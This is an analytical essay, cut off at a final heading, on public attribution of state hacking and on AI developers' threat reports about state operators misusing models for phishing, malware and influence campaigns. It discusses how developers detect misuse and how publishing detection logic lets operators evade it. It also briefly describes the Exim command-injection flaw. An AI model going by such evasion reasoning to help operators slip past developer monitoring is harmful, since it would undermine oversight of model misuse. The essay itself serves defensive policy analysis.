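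Eichensehr argues in Just Security's *Cyberattack Attribution and International Law* that a state that publicly accuses another should have a legal duty to provide enough evidence for other governments, companies and academics to cross-check the claim. Her main reason is that customary international law depends on a record of what states do. States rarely admit to hacking, so accusations are one of the few sources for that record in cyberspace, and a false one could mislead everyone about which behaviour is normal. An innocent state would also struggle to refute an accusation that came with no evidence. She adds that "trust us" accusations rarely persuade anyone but close allies.

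Governments object that publishing evidence reveals how they obtained it. Eichensehr answers that companies and universities often make attributions without secret sources, and that the United States already publishes a good deal of evidence, so a duty to do so would change its legal position more than its behaviour. This argument is convincing for attacks that leave traces on victims' computers, but weaker where the decisive evidence comes from inside the attacker's network.

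Publishing a little evidence can also be worse than publishing none, as Egloff's *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* shows with the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. The hackers destroyed data and threatened cinemas that planned to show a comedy about North Korea. In December the FBI blamed North Korea, citing similarities to earlier malware, but several well-known security experts thought the similarities could just as easily point to someone else. In January the FBI's director, James Comey, revealed that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real internet addresses. Sceptics immediately disputed that too. The government published its fullest case in 2018, in a criminal complaint against a North Korean hacker.

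Accused states can exploit such doubts. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, attributed the DNC hack to two Russian groups on 14 June 2016. The next day the GRU invented a lone hacker called Guccifer 2.0, who claimed responsibility for the break-in and released stolen documents to prove it. The US government did not publicly blame Russia until 7 October. After the election, Donald Trump still suggested that the hacker could be "somebody sitting in a bed someplace".

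Egloff concludes from these cases that an accuser doesn't need specific evidence to succeed, but his examples support a narrower conclusion. In the Sony case, the FBI released fragments that readers could explain in other ways, not enough evidence to check the claim. It is also unclear whether the NotPetya accusation convinced anyone who did not already trust the accusers.

### China's objections and its own accusations

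Fan Yang, a legal scholar at Xiamen University, makes the Chinese case in Levite, Lu and colleagues' *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (2022), a set of papers by the Carnegie Endowment in Washington and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Yang objects to accusations that lack adequate evidence or a legal argument connecting the hackers to the state, not to public attribution in principle. He thinks such accusations are so easy to make that they deter no one, look like slander to the accused, and stir up populism that leaves the accuser's government less room to compromise. He also warns that a state that is constantly accused will grow resentful and "eventually erupt".

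Yang distinguishes four standards of proof that international courts have used. From lowest to highest, they are indicative evidence, a balance of probabilities, "clear and convincing" evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. He would normally require "clear and convincing" evidence for a public accusation, in enough detail for others to cross-check it, and would adjust the standard to the severity of the charge. Showing that an attack came from a country's territory would not be enough to blame its government. States that made false accusations could be legally responsible for them.

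Yang and Eichensehr largely agree on cross-checking, and he cites her for the view that a few credible accusations are better than many doubtful ones. Unlike her, he would also require an accuser to consult the accused state in confidence first, within a time limit, as members of the World Trade Organization do before a formal dispute. Scott Collard, an American contributor to the same volume, draws a similar idea from naval history. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to handle dangerous manoeuvres between their ships through military attachés and yearly meetings, which reduced the pressure to respond in public.

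Private consultation could prevent mistakes, but it also gives a guilty state time to destroy evidence and prepare a denial. Naval officers mostly argue about manoeuvres that both sides saw, whereas hackers usually deny any involvement. A high standard of proof also benefits states that rely on secrecy, since their accusers must reveal more to meet it. These objections don't make Yang's standard wrong, and the standard would apply to China too.

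China began making such accusations in 2020, according to Rupp and Paulus. In 2022 it alleged that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had hacked a Chinese military research university. In April 2025 police in the city of Harbin named three people they described as NSA agents, accused them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, and offered rewards for information. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's standard time. Russia accused the NSA in 2023 of compromising thousands of Apple phones to spy on diplomats.

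The practice of accusing has clearly spread. If accusations are opening bids in setting norms, these could show that everyone is starting to accept the same rules. A simpler reading is that each side accuses the other of spying and neither intends to stop its own.

### What norm a company can build

A company's accusation cannot help build customary law, but it can supply facts to governments, as CrowdStrike did nearly four months before the US government blamed Russia. For reasons like this, Eichensehr (2020) favours many public and private accusers, and would have any international attribution body supplement rather than replace them. But companies can also add mistakes to the record. Yang notes that security firms may accuse states to win influence and sell products, and that international law does not govern the firms when they do.

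A developer has more authority over its own product than over how states behave. If it shows that it enforces its terms of use, other developers can adopt the same limits or decline to. Governments are badly placed to set norms against espionage because they spy themselves, but a company with no spies can forbid every customer to use its model to break into other people's networks, without settling whether a state may lawfully do so.

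Such a rule is only credible if it applies to everyone. Egloff observes that most threat intelligence firms are based in Western countries and rarely expose Western operations, partly because of their clients and political sensibilities. If a developer publishes cases only from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, readers in those countries will reasonably suspect that the rule is aimed at adversaries rather than at hacking in general. If the developer has found no other cases, it could make that easier to believe by explaining how it searches for misuse and whether it investigates customers in its own country and allied governments the same way.

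A company can also set out a rule without naming the government that broke it. Baram gives the example of Singapore, which in 2018 published many details of a hack on its main health provider and attributed it to a state, but did not say which one. Finnemore and Hollis would count even "we do not know who did this, but it happened, and it was bad" as an accusation. Eichensehr objects that an accusation has to accuse somebody. Whether or not it counts as an accusation, such a statement is enough to tell customers what a developer forbids.

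If OpenAI wants to use its "water army" case to establish that nobody may run fake commenters with ChatGPT, it can leave out the word "Chinese" without weakening the argument. The country matters if the point is that a government was behind the accounts, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

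## Technical warnings about Russian hackers: what defenders gain and what detection loses

People who run the networks that hackers attack need to know what to look for and what to fix first, so a diplomatic accusation does little for them. The Swiss and American governments have both published technical warnings about Russian hackers for these readers. The Swiss warning doesn't mention Russia, while the American one names the military unit.

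### The Swiss report and the American advisory

Hackers had access to the network of RUAG, a defence technology company owned by the Swiss government, from at least September 2014, which is as far back as its logs go. They sent out about 23 gigabytes of data, counting duplicates and the malware's routine status messages. In May 2016 the Swiss government's computer emergency team, GovCERT.ch, published its findings in *APT Case RUAG*. The report identified the malware as part of the Turla family and linked the break-in to a group that had infiltrated European governments and companies over the previous decade.

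Most of the report explains how the group works. In other cases, the hackers had planted hidden redirects on websites their targets were likely to visit. The redirects led to a server that checked whether the visitor's internet address was on a target list and collected details about the visitor's computer. The hackers then decided by hand whether to infect it. Inside RUAG, only a few infected machines contacted the outside world. They passed orders to the rest and collected stolen files from them, so most infected machines never made a connection that might have looked suspicious. GovCERT.ch listed 15 web addresses and 12 file fingerprints for other organisations to search for.

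GovCERT.ch chose not to say who was behind the attack. It thought that finding enough proof was nearly impossible, and that the answer was not very important because many actors break into networks and nothing justifies it. SecurityWeek's *Attack on Swiss Defense Firm Linked to Turla Cyberspies* called the group "Russia-linked", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *RUAG espionage* lists Russia as the suspected sponsor. By not naming a state, Switzerland avoided making an accusation that its experts thought was nearly impossible to prove. But they had published the name Turla, so any reader could look up the likely sponsor.

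On 28 May 2020 the NSA warned about a flaw in Exim, a program that runs on more than half of the mail servers reachable from the internet. An attacker could hide a command in the sender field of an email, and the server would run it with full administrator rights. The NSA's *Sandworm Actors Exploiting Vulnerability in Exim Mail Transfer Agent* (2020) reports that the GRU's Unit 74455, which was behind NotPetya, had been using the flaw since at least August 2019. The hackers made servers download a script that tried to add privileged users and switch off security settings.

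Most of the technical content was old. Exim's maintainers had released a fix almost a year earlier, on 5 June 2019, and Snort, a common intrusion detection system, already had a rule for detecting the attack. The NSA added only two internet addresses and a domain as indicators of compromise. The main news was who was using the flaw, which makes this a fairly good case for studying what naming the attacker adds to a warning.

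### Whether naming Russia made administrators patch

The NSA had set up a new cybersecurity directorate the year before. According to CyberScoop's *NSA calls out Russian military hackers targeting mail relay software*, the directorate's earlier advisories had not explicitly blamed a government. In one about Turla, it said only that the group was "widely reported to be associated with Russian actors".

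Anne Neuberger, who ran the directorate, explained the change in August 2020. She said that administrators have far more flaws to fix than they have time or money for, and that when the NSA tells them a foreign intelligence service is using a particular one, "we see network administrators moving quickly and addressing it". ExecutiveGov (2020) reported that she gave a similar reason in October for highlighting flaws that China was using.

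Her argument is plausible. Administrators already had reason to fix Exim, since attackers had begun exploiting the flaw within days of its disclosure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported several campaigns to install cryptocurrency miners in its *Advisory* on Exim, and counted over 174,000 British devices that were still vulnerable. But a miner mostly steals computing power, so a busy administrator might reasonably postpone the fix, whereas Russian military intelligence is a more serious threat to a mail server.

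The published counts of vulnerable servers can't confirm that administrators moved quickly after the NSA's warning. *CVE-2019-10149*, by the security firm Tenable, put the number of potentially vulnerable systems at over 4.1 million in June 2019. After the warning, Tenable found close to half a million, according to TechTarget's *Attacks on Exim vulnerability continue one year later* (2020). The number fell by almost nine-tenths in a year, but Help Net Security's *NSA warns about Sandworm APT exploiting Exim flaw* describes a steady decline as administrators upgraded, and Tenable's two counts don't show how much of the drop came after the warning.

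Another firm, RiskIQ, counted more than 900,000 vulnerable servers on 1 May 2020, four weeks before the advisory. Duo's *Many Exim Servers Remain Vulnerable to Year-Old Flaw* (2020) gives about 900,000 nearly a week after the advisory. Duo took its number from RiskIQ, so the two figures may be the same count and are weak evidence that the warning had no effect. RiskIQ also included servers with any of three Exim flaws. BitSight found 250,000 potentially vulnerable systems, and Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) found about 87,500. These estimates differ by a factor of ten, so even a large effect of the advisory would be hard to see.

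The remaining evidence is Neuberger's own observation. She was well placed to watch American networks, but she was also defending her agency's policy. A convincing test would count the same servers in the same way before and after a warning that names the state, and compare them with servers whose owners got the warning without the name. An agency could do this by randomly choosing which owners get each version.

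Making the fix easier may matter more than naming the attacker. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations described another case in which officials asked Microsoft for a simpler way to patch, and it built a one-click tool. The number of vulnerable American systems fell from over 100,000 to under 10,000 by the end of that week. The speaker credited both the tool and the messaging, so this case does not isolate one cause either. Some Exim users would have been hard to reach with any message. Bob Rudis, Rapid7's chief data scientist, told TechTarget that manufacturers build Exim into their appliances without always telling customers. Those customers could read that the GRU was attacking Exim and not realise that the warning applied to them.

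Even if Neuberger is right, her argument doesn't require naming Russia. She spoke of a "nation-state intelligence service", and the NSA official who explained the advisory to CyberScoop spoke of a "significant nation-state malicious actor". An agency can say that much without identifying the country. Naming the country helps readers who know that a particular state is interested in them, such as a Ukrainian power company. It probably also brings more press coverage, and so reaches administrators who don't read advisories. But the effect is likely to wear off if agencies link every flaw to a hostile state, because administrators will again have a long list with no order of priority.

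### How disclosure reduces what the discloser can see

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson describe the choice a government faces when it knows another state has broken a rule. Publishing what it knows may help hold the violator to account, which they call an incrimination benefit. It may also let the violator and others change their behaviour in ways that harm the government, which they call an adaptation cost. When both are large, the government has a "disclosure dilemma". In 1962 the United States published its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba and won a great deal of support. In March 1963, a CIA memo warned that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

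A report on hackers shows them what investigators can see. If it lists servers, the hackers learn which ones investigators have found. By comparing the list with their own records, they may work out which mistake gave them away. They can also guess which of their servers investigators haven't found.

The hackers then replace what the report exposed. GovCERT.ch counted this as a benefit because it forces them to choose their targets more carefully or pay for different malware and servers. It also hurts defenders who had learned to recognise the old tools, as happened when APT10 began separating its campaigns after 2017.

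Other hackers can also copy what they read. GovCERT.ch believes the Turla hackers did this themselves, deriving one of their backdoors from LOKI2, a program for smuggling out data that the hacker magazine *Phrack* published in 1997. It also found that they took their scripts for profiling visitors from a publicly available toolkit. In the Exim case, a Tenable researcher told TechTarget that attackers needed only about four days because working example code was on GitHub. Ideas can spread as well as code. Egloff and Smeets mention an argument that Iran expanded its influence operations after seeing how much attention Russia's had received.

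Carnegie and Carson note that a discloser loses little if the target can't adapt or would have learned the same thing anyway. The Exim advisory fits this description. Its example code and detection rule were already public, so the NSA taught imitators almost nothing. The agency revealed that it had traced the activity to one GRU unit but did not explain how. The method was the part worth protecting, since the agency's knowledge comes partly from foreign intelligence that reaches into "adversary space", as the NSA's Rob Joyce put it in CSIS's *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA’s Rob Joyce*.

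The Swiss also had little left to lose by publishing. Before their report came out, press leaks had already ended the investigators' chance to watch the intruders at RUAG, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyber Espionage Report*. Both governments disclosed under easy conditions, so their experience is a poor guide to cases where the discloser still has a good view of the attackers.

Naming a state can lead to demands for proof. Baram finds in *Public Secrets* (2023) that less democratic countries tend to deny cyber operations publicly. After a denial, people ask for evidence, and the accuser must either refuse or reveal more about its sources, as the FBI did after the Sony attack. The Swiss accused no government, so they had no denial to answer. Baram's work on the 2020 and 2021 attacks between Iran and Israel places these choices on a scale from silence to full publicity with attribution. A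 victim can stop partway, as the Swiss did, and the best choice depends on the circumstances of both sides.

### Costly tools, common tools and watching the reaction

An unknown tool is valuable to hackers because defenders don't recognise it. Once someone publishes its fingerprint, every organisation can search for it, including victims who didn't know they had been hacked, so a single report can end many operations at once. Reporting common tools can't do this, because defenders already know them. Turla moved through RUAG's network partly with standard Windows commands, which defenders can't simply block because administrators use them too.

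Turla organised its malware to limit such losses. It first infected a machine with a simple program, used this for a few days or weeks to judge whether the machine was interesting, and only then installed its more elaborate malware. GovCERT.ch calls the simple programs "giveaway trojans", since the hackers lose little if a defender finds one. It says this approach works only until someone discovers and publishes the elaborate malware.

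In Turla's case, however, exposure had less effect than this reasoning suggests. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, had publicised the Turla campaign in 2014, but the hackers were most active at RUAG from September to December 2015. The malware family dated back to at least 2007, and GovCERT.ch inferred from the years of maintenance and bug fixes that the group still considered it an asset. Exposing a tool hurts its owner only to the extent that defenders then search for it. Egloff and Smeets suggest that the Swiss report may have forced Turla's developers to redesign their malware, but the group's record before 2016 gives some reason to doubt it.

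Investigators can also learn from how a group reacts. Egloff and Smeets point out that hackers surprised by a report will hurry to clean up and find out how they were caught, and may expose other parts of their operation. A government could even reveal only the methods it is worst at detecting, hoping to push the group towards those it detects well. This is difficult because the government has to predict what the group will do, keep watching after publication, and warn colleagues who track similar groups with the same techniques.

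At RUAG, the investigators watched the thieves before publishing. The old logs showed how much data had left the network but not what was in it, so the investigators installed a wiretap to record the contents from then on. The risk of waiting like this is that the thieves may keep stealing data.

### What changes when an AI developer is the discloser

Several organisations usually track an important hacking group, so if one loses sight of it, another may still see it. Canadian intelligence and Kaspersky, for example, were both following the same French spying operation, according to Egloff and Smeets. But a developer is normally the only observer of what operators type into its chatbot. If it stays silent, probably nobody else can explain how they used the model, and if it loses sight of them, nobody else has the same view. Both the benefit and the risk of disclosure in Carnegie and Carson's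 dilemma are therefore greater for a developer than they were for the NSA with Exim.

Part of the loss in detection comes from the ban and part from the report. A detailed report can show banned operators, and those the developer has not caught, how the developer detects misuse. Suppose a developer bans 100 operators and publishes nothing about its methods. Seventy return with new accounts, and it recognises half of them, or 35. If it had published its methods in detail, perhaps only 50 would return, and it would recognise one in five, or 10. It would then recognise 25 fewer operators, 10 because fewer return and 15 because those who return hide better. The numbers are invented, but they show why a developer should track the two effects separately.

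Where the operators go also matters. A competitor can recognise them if the first developer has told it what to look for, but nobody can do that if they switch to an open-weight model. Switching may still reduce the harm they do if the open-weight model is worse at the task. Someone who wants fluent comments for fake accounts can probably manage with almost any recent model, so driving them away makes them harder to detect and does little to reduce the harm. A hacker who needs a model to find unknown flaws in software may lose much more by switching.

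Neuberger's reason for naming a state is also weaker for a developer. Her readers could act on the warning by updating Exim, but an administrator who learns that Russian hackers used a chatbot to draft phishing emails has nothing to update. The state's name helps readers set priorities only if the report also gives them something to do, such as searching for a particular piece of code or checking whether the operators were studying their sector. If the developer knows who the targets were, it can warn them more quickly by contacting them directly.

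Carnegie and Carson propose disclosing sensitive information to international bodies that can keep it secret, although such bodies are usually praised for spreading information. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) applies this idea to nuclear intelligence, which a properly equipped body can analyse and act on without publishing. Similar sharing worked at RUAG, where, according to GovCERT.ch, investigators discovered the break-in because partner organisations shared information with each other. A developer can also give evidence to a government cyber agency or to other developers, as Anthropic did with indicators from its 2025 espionage case. However, whoever holds the information decides what to share. Carnegie and Carson warn that this gives informed states a quiet influence over what international bodies do, and a developer that reports only some cases would have the same kind of influence.

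### A ladder of detail

A developer that decides to publish can still choose how much to reveal.

| What the developer publishes | Likely gain | Likely loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state | Organisations that this state targets can give the case priority | Reveals little about detection, but a denial may create pressure to publish evidence |
| The group | Defenders can combine the case with everything already known about the group | The group learns that the developer has connected its accounts to earlier operations |
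| Methods | Others can recognise the same approach, even from different operators | Imitators learn from it, and the group knows which habits to change |
| Indicators | Others can search their own records for exact matches | The group abandons whatever is on the list |
| Detection logic | Other developers can find operators whom nobody has caught before | Every operator learns what to avoid |

A warning can cover one step without covering the others. GovCERT.ch left out the state but gave plenty of detail on the group, its methods and its indicators. The NSA included something from every step, but it added little new information beyond the names.

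Operators often replace indicators such as internet addresses, so defenders lose little by revealing them, but the indicators also soon stop being useful. Neuberger said in Inside Cybersecurity's *New NSA cyber director says adding context to threat information is key* that recipients had complained that the addresses the NSA shared were often out of date by the time they arrived. Sending such details to other companies within days is therefore more useful than saving them for a report months later.

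Indicators can also point to innocent people. Most of the servers Turla used against RUAG hosted other people's websites, which it had hijacked. Searching for the domain names alone would turn up ordinary visits, so GovCERT.ch told readers to search for full web addresses. A developer has the same problem with IP addresses, since the hackers may share a VPN with thousands of other customers.

A developer's position differs most from the NSA's on publishing detection logic. The NSA could safely point to the Snort rule because attacks on the Exim flaw usually look alike whoever sends them, although it warned that some variants might escape detection. Anyone with a mail server could use the rule. A developer's detection depends more on operators' habits, such as how their accounts relate to one another and what they ask for over time, and operators can change these once they know they matter.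 Readers outside the industry couldn't use the logic because they don't have the developer's logs. Other developers could, but they can receive it privately.

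## Threat reports by Microsoft, OpenAI and Google since 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI each published a report on five hacking groups that had been using OpenAI's models. They tied two of the groups to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. These were the first threat reports by AI developers, and both companies were needed because each had seen only part of what the groups were doing.

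Microsoft's analysts follow hackers across its customers' networks. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reports that they tracked more than 300 groups, including 160 state groups. They already knew some of the infrastructure the five groups used. When they saw AI use coming from it, they passed the details to OpenAI, which could find the matching accounts, see what the users had asked for and close the accounts.

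| Group | Also known as | Microsoft's wording on the sponsor | What the group asked the model for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forest Blizzard | APT28, Fancy Bear | Linked to the GRU's Unit 26165 | Satellite and radar technology, basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima | "North Korean threat actor" | Experts on North Korea, known software flaws, text for phishing |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten | Assessed to be connected to Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails, code, ways to evade detection |
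| Charcoal Typhoon | Aquatic Panda, RedHotel | Chinese "state-affiliated" | Companies and security tools, scripts, translation |
| Salmon Typhoon | APT4, Maverick Panda | Chinese "state-affiliated" | Translation of technical papers, intelligence agencies, coding errors |

Most of these requests would look harmless if anybody else made them. Engineers ask about radar imaging, and Microsoft compared some of Salmon Typhoon's questions to ordinary web searches. A few requests were more incriminating, such as Crimson Sandstorm's request for an email that would lure prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built. But without Microsoft's tip, OpenAI would probably have had no reason to investigate a question about satellites. Here the attribution came first, whereas in most of OpenAI's later cases investigators started from suspicious accounts and tried to work out who was behind them.

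This method is only as reliable as Microsoft's knowledge of the infrastructure. If Microsoft had mislabelled a server, OpenAI would have repeated the mistake, so the two companies' statements were not independent. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor. Neither company published indicators of compromise or explained how it had tied a particular account to a group.

It is unclear what defenders gained from learning the groups' names. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had seen a significant attack that used the models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described the models' help to hackers as limited and incremental. Microsoft published a list of nine ways hackers could use language models, which would have been just as useful without the groups' names. It also promised to tell other AI companies when it saw a hacking group using their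 services, and to give them enough data to check for themselves. OpenAI promised to keep reporting on state-affiliated misuse "when warranted", but did not say when a report would be warranted.

### OpenAI's cases from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) covers five propaganda operations: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran, and one by STOIC, a commercial company in Israel. OpenAI attributed the Israeli campaign to STOIC but not to any government. About a week later, The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for it, which the ministry denied. The newspaper relied on officials and documents, sources a developer does not normally have.

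OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between its first report and October 2025, but this count is not limited to state operations. Three of the eight case studies in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are about scams.

The reports show operators turning to models from more than one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes two operations, apparently from China, that used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American lab. One seemed to involve surveillance, and the other produced anti-American articles in Spanish. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that some Chinese-language accounts had asked ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and had asked how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

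In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z". The next year Anthropic exposed an influence operation that had used its own models, and the details in its report allowed OpenAI to link that operation to the actor behind A2Z. This is a good argument for publishing details. If Anthropic had shared them privately, they would have reached only the companies it thought might have related evidence.

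In August 2026 OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that people in Russia were promoting with ChatGPT. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. It also listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

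The operators had told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. But they did not write the website's articles with ChatGPT, and one article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences. OpenAI said it could not determine their relationship to the operators.

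### The Russian research centre and the Iranian journalists

OpenAI's October 2026 report covers the Social Research Center, the Russian front whose local staff did not know whom they were working for. The operators' best-documented success was separate from the centre. They told their superior that they had posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools asking them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. A Polish report then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera, as Huo describes.

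OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific group, Antoniuk notes, but it saw possible links to a Russian organisation called Politology, or La Compania, reportedly a successor to the influence business of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) cites as evidence that the operators had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. They had also claimed credit for stunts that others had traced to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs.

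The claims of credit are weak evidence, because OpenAI also found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and they may have done the same with Politology's stunts. According to leaked documents that Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, published in February 2026, Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. Attributing the Latin American campaign to the service therefore depends on two uncertain links, one between the campaign and Politology and one between Politology and the service. OpenAI claimed neither, and said it could not tell whether the same organisation was behind both operations. In July 2026 other investigators found invoices showing that Politology was paying for ChatGPT and Claude. If the invoices are genuine, OpenAI and Anthropic should have matching payment records, which would be much better evidence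 than the operators' claims.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the war between the United States and Iran. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The first appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, the month of OpenAI's report. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a company for hire, but could not identify the company.

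OpenAI did not name the outlets either, but reporters did. The outlets included the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, and Middle East Monitor in Britain, which had published at least 21 of the articles. Middle East Monitor has since taken down the authors' pages, while the posts on Daily Kos were still up when Huo wrote. An editor needs the fake bylines to find and remove planted articles, while knowing that the articles came from Iran helps to explain why someone planted them.

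### How OpenAI judges an operation's reach

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation's content travels beyond the accounts its operators control.

| Category | What has happened | Example from OpenAI's reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The content stays in one community on one platform | The June 2026 campaigns about data centres |
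| 2 | It appears on several platforms without catching on, or catches on in one | The highest rating among the five operations of May 2024 |
| 3 | It appears on several platforms and reaches some real audiences | The International Burke Institute (low end) |
| 4 | It spreads beyond social media, for example into the press | The Iranian journalists' articles |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | The Russian campaign in Latin America |
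| 6 | It leads to a policy response or a call for violence | None |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports the two highest ratings and adds that OpenAI put the Iranians' social media comments only in category 2. OpenAI has exposed 30 influence operations since 2024, and found that those that got into real news outlets tended to reach further than those relying on fake accounts.

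Outsiders can check most of what the scale measures. OpenAI checked the Russian operators' claims about the Peruvian affair by looking for the stories, which it found in the Peruvian and Polish press. Follower counts are less reliable. In its report on an operation called "Vague Focus", OpenAI discounted an X account with 17,000 followers because the account had posted for three days in 2014, gone silent for almost ten years and come back under another name, as hijacked accounts tend to do. OpenAI said it had too little evidence to rate the operation's covert approaches to people.

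But a single event can change a rating a lot, and the scale does not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Without one politician's reaction, the Peruvian affair would presumably have stayed in category 4. He might well have said something similar about Bandera anyway, since the subject has divided Poles and Ukrainians for decades. The Burke Institute's operators ran Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each and reached only the low end of category 3.

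### Whether exposure advertises an operation

Exposure may even help the people it is meant to harm. OpenAI's May 2024 report included Doppelganger, a Russian operation known for copying the websites of Western newspapers. Later that year, journalists obtained internal files from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor behind it. Thomas Rid, a scholar of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the agency had exaggerated its influence to its funders. In his view, anxious Western coverage gave the campaign its biggest boost, because the agency could present it as proof of success.

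Many of the operators in OpenAI's reports have this incentive. STOIC sells influence, a marketing company seems to have run "Stop News", and the Iranian operators were apparently for hire. The Russian operators in Latin America already padded their reports to their superior. OpenAI has now publicly given their operation its highest rating to date, and they could cite that rating in their next report.

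Publishing engagement figures can also discredit an operation with its clients. "Stop News" resumed in 2025 after OpenAI had exposed it in October 2024, and OpenAI (2025) reported that its main X account had 172 followers and that no post had received more than four retweets. Its YouTube videos had about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared or cited them. OpenAI also re-examined its original category 3 rating, which had relied largely on apparent partnerships with other organisations.

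A developer that exposes an influence operation should report the operation's failures as carefully as its successes, and name the events for which the operators falsely claimed credit. If the operation reached nobody, the developer can leave it out, since there is no audience to warn and the publicity may help the contractor behind it more than the loss of its accounts hurts. This argument is weaker for hackers, because their employers can judge them by the files they steal.

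### Google's reports

Google makes Gemini and also owns Mandiant, the firm that exposed the Chinese army's hackers in 2013, so it can do alone what Microsoft and OpenAI did together. In January 2025 it published its first report on Gemini, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*. Google had found government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries using the model, with those from Iran and China the most active, but had not seen them gain new abilities from it.

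Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, Gemini, and the group's own research. It describes how APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test code for exploiting them, on a scale that would be impractical without AI. APT27, a Chinese group, used Gemini to speed up work on an application for managing a fleet of devices. The application passed traffic through three devices in a row, where an ordinary VPN typically uses one, so Google concluded that the hackers were probably building a network to hide where their attacks came from.

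Google could make this judgement more easily than either Microsoft or OpenAI could have in February 2024, because it could see the code as the hackers developed it and its analysts knew what such networks look like.

Sometimes Google has only the finished malware. It attributed two programs used against Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, to suspected Russian hackers, and inferred that a language model had written parts of them. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving time 32 times just to look harmless. CANFAIL contains comments explaining that certain blocks of code do nothing. This kind of evidence can show that hackers used AI, but not which company's model they used or what else they asked it.

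Google's wording is sometimes inconsistent. In the May report, it refers to "state-sponsored" hackers in a heading but writes beneath it that the activity is "associated with" China and North Korea, so readers who only skim the headings will get the stronger claim. On propaganda, Google named Saudi Arabia alongside Russia, Iran and China, a less predictable list than most.

Google published further editions in September and November. The main finding of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 16 November 2026 was that hackers had moved from prompting models to running teams of AI agents, which Kidwai (2026) reported to a general audience in *Google Issues Ominous Warning*. The tracker opens with a button for requesting a demonstration of Google's threat intelligence product, and the accompanying post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (Google, 2026), promotes a security service that uses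 Gemini. Google therefore profits if its readers are worried, which is a reason to check the evidence behind each claim.

### Which groups came back

At least two of the five state hacking groups exposed in February 2024 appear in later reports, which suggests that exposure did not deter them. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose methods were consistent with Velvet Chollima, another name for Emerald Sleet. That November, Google reported that APT28, or Forest Blizzard, was attacking Ukraine with malware that used an AI model to write its commands. The malware used Qwen, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, so OpenAI could not have seen any of this.

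Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon are harder to trace. They may have given up on AI models, opened new accounts that nobody has connected to them, or moved to a model whose developer does not publish reports. Security firms also use different names for the same groups, so a developer may not know that it has encountered a group before. Salmon Typhoon's absence would mean little, since Microsoft describes more than a decade of activity with long quiet periods.

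Exposed propagandists returned too. "Stop News" came back to ChatGPT within a year, and the actor behind "A2Z" turned up at Anthropic.

These repeat sightings show that naming a group does not reliably drive it away. They are not enough to determine whether naming has reduced misuse, because the number of sightings also depends on how good developers are at spotting operators. In 2024 OpenAI said its AI tools had cut some investigations from weeks or months to days. If half as many operators returned but OpenAI became three times as likely to catch each one, its reports would include 50% more returning operators. The rise in ratings from 2 to 5 is ambiguous for a similar reason. The Russian campaign may have been unusually successful, or OpenAI may have learned about its success only because the operators wrote their internal reports with ChatGPT.

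OpenAI could run a better test with data it already has. It does not publicise every ban, so it could compare how often and how quickly operators return after publicised and unpublicised bans. The publicised operators may be more persistent to begin with, so OpenAI would need to compare similar cases, or delay publication in a random half of cases. It could publish the two return rates without revealing anything about how it recognised the operators.

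### Who publishes, and how governments answer

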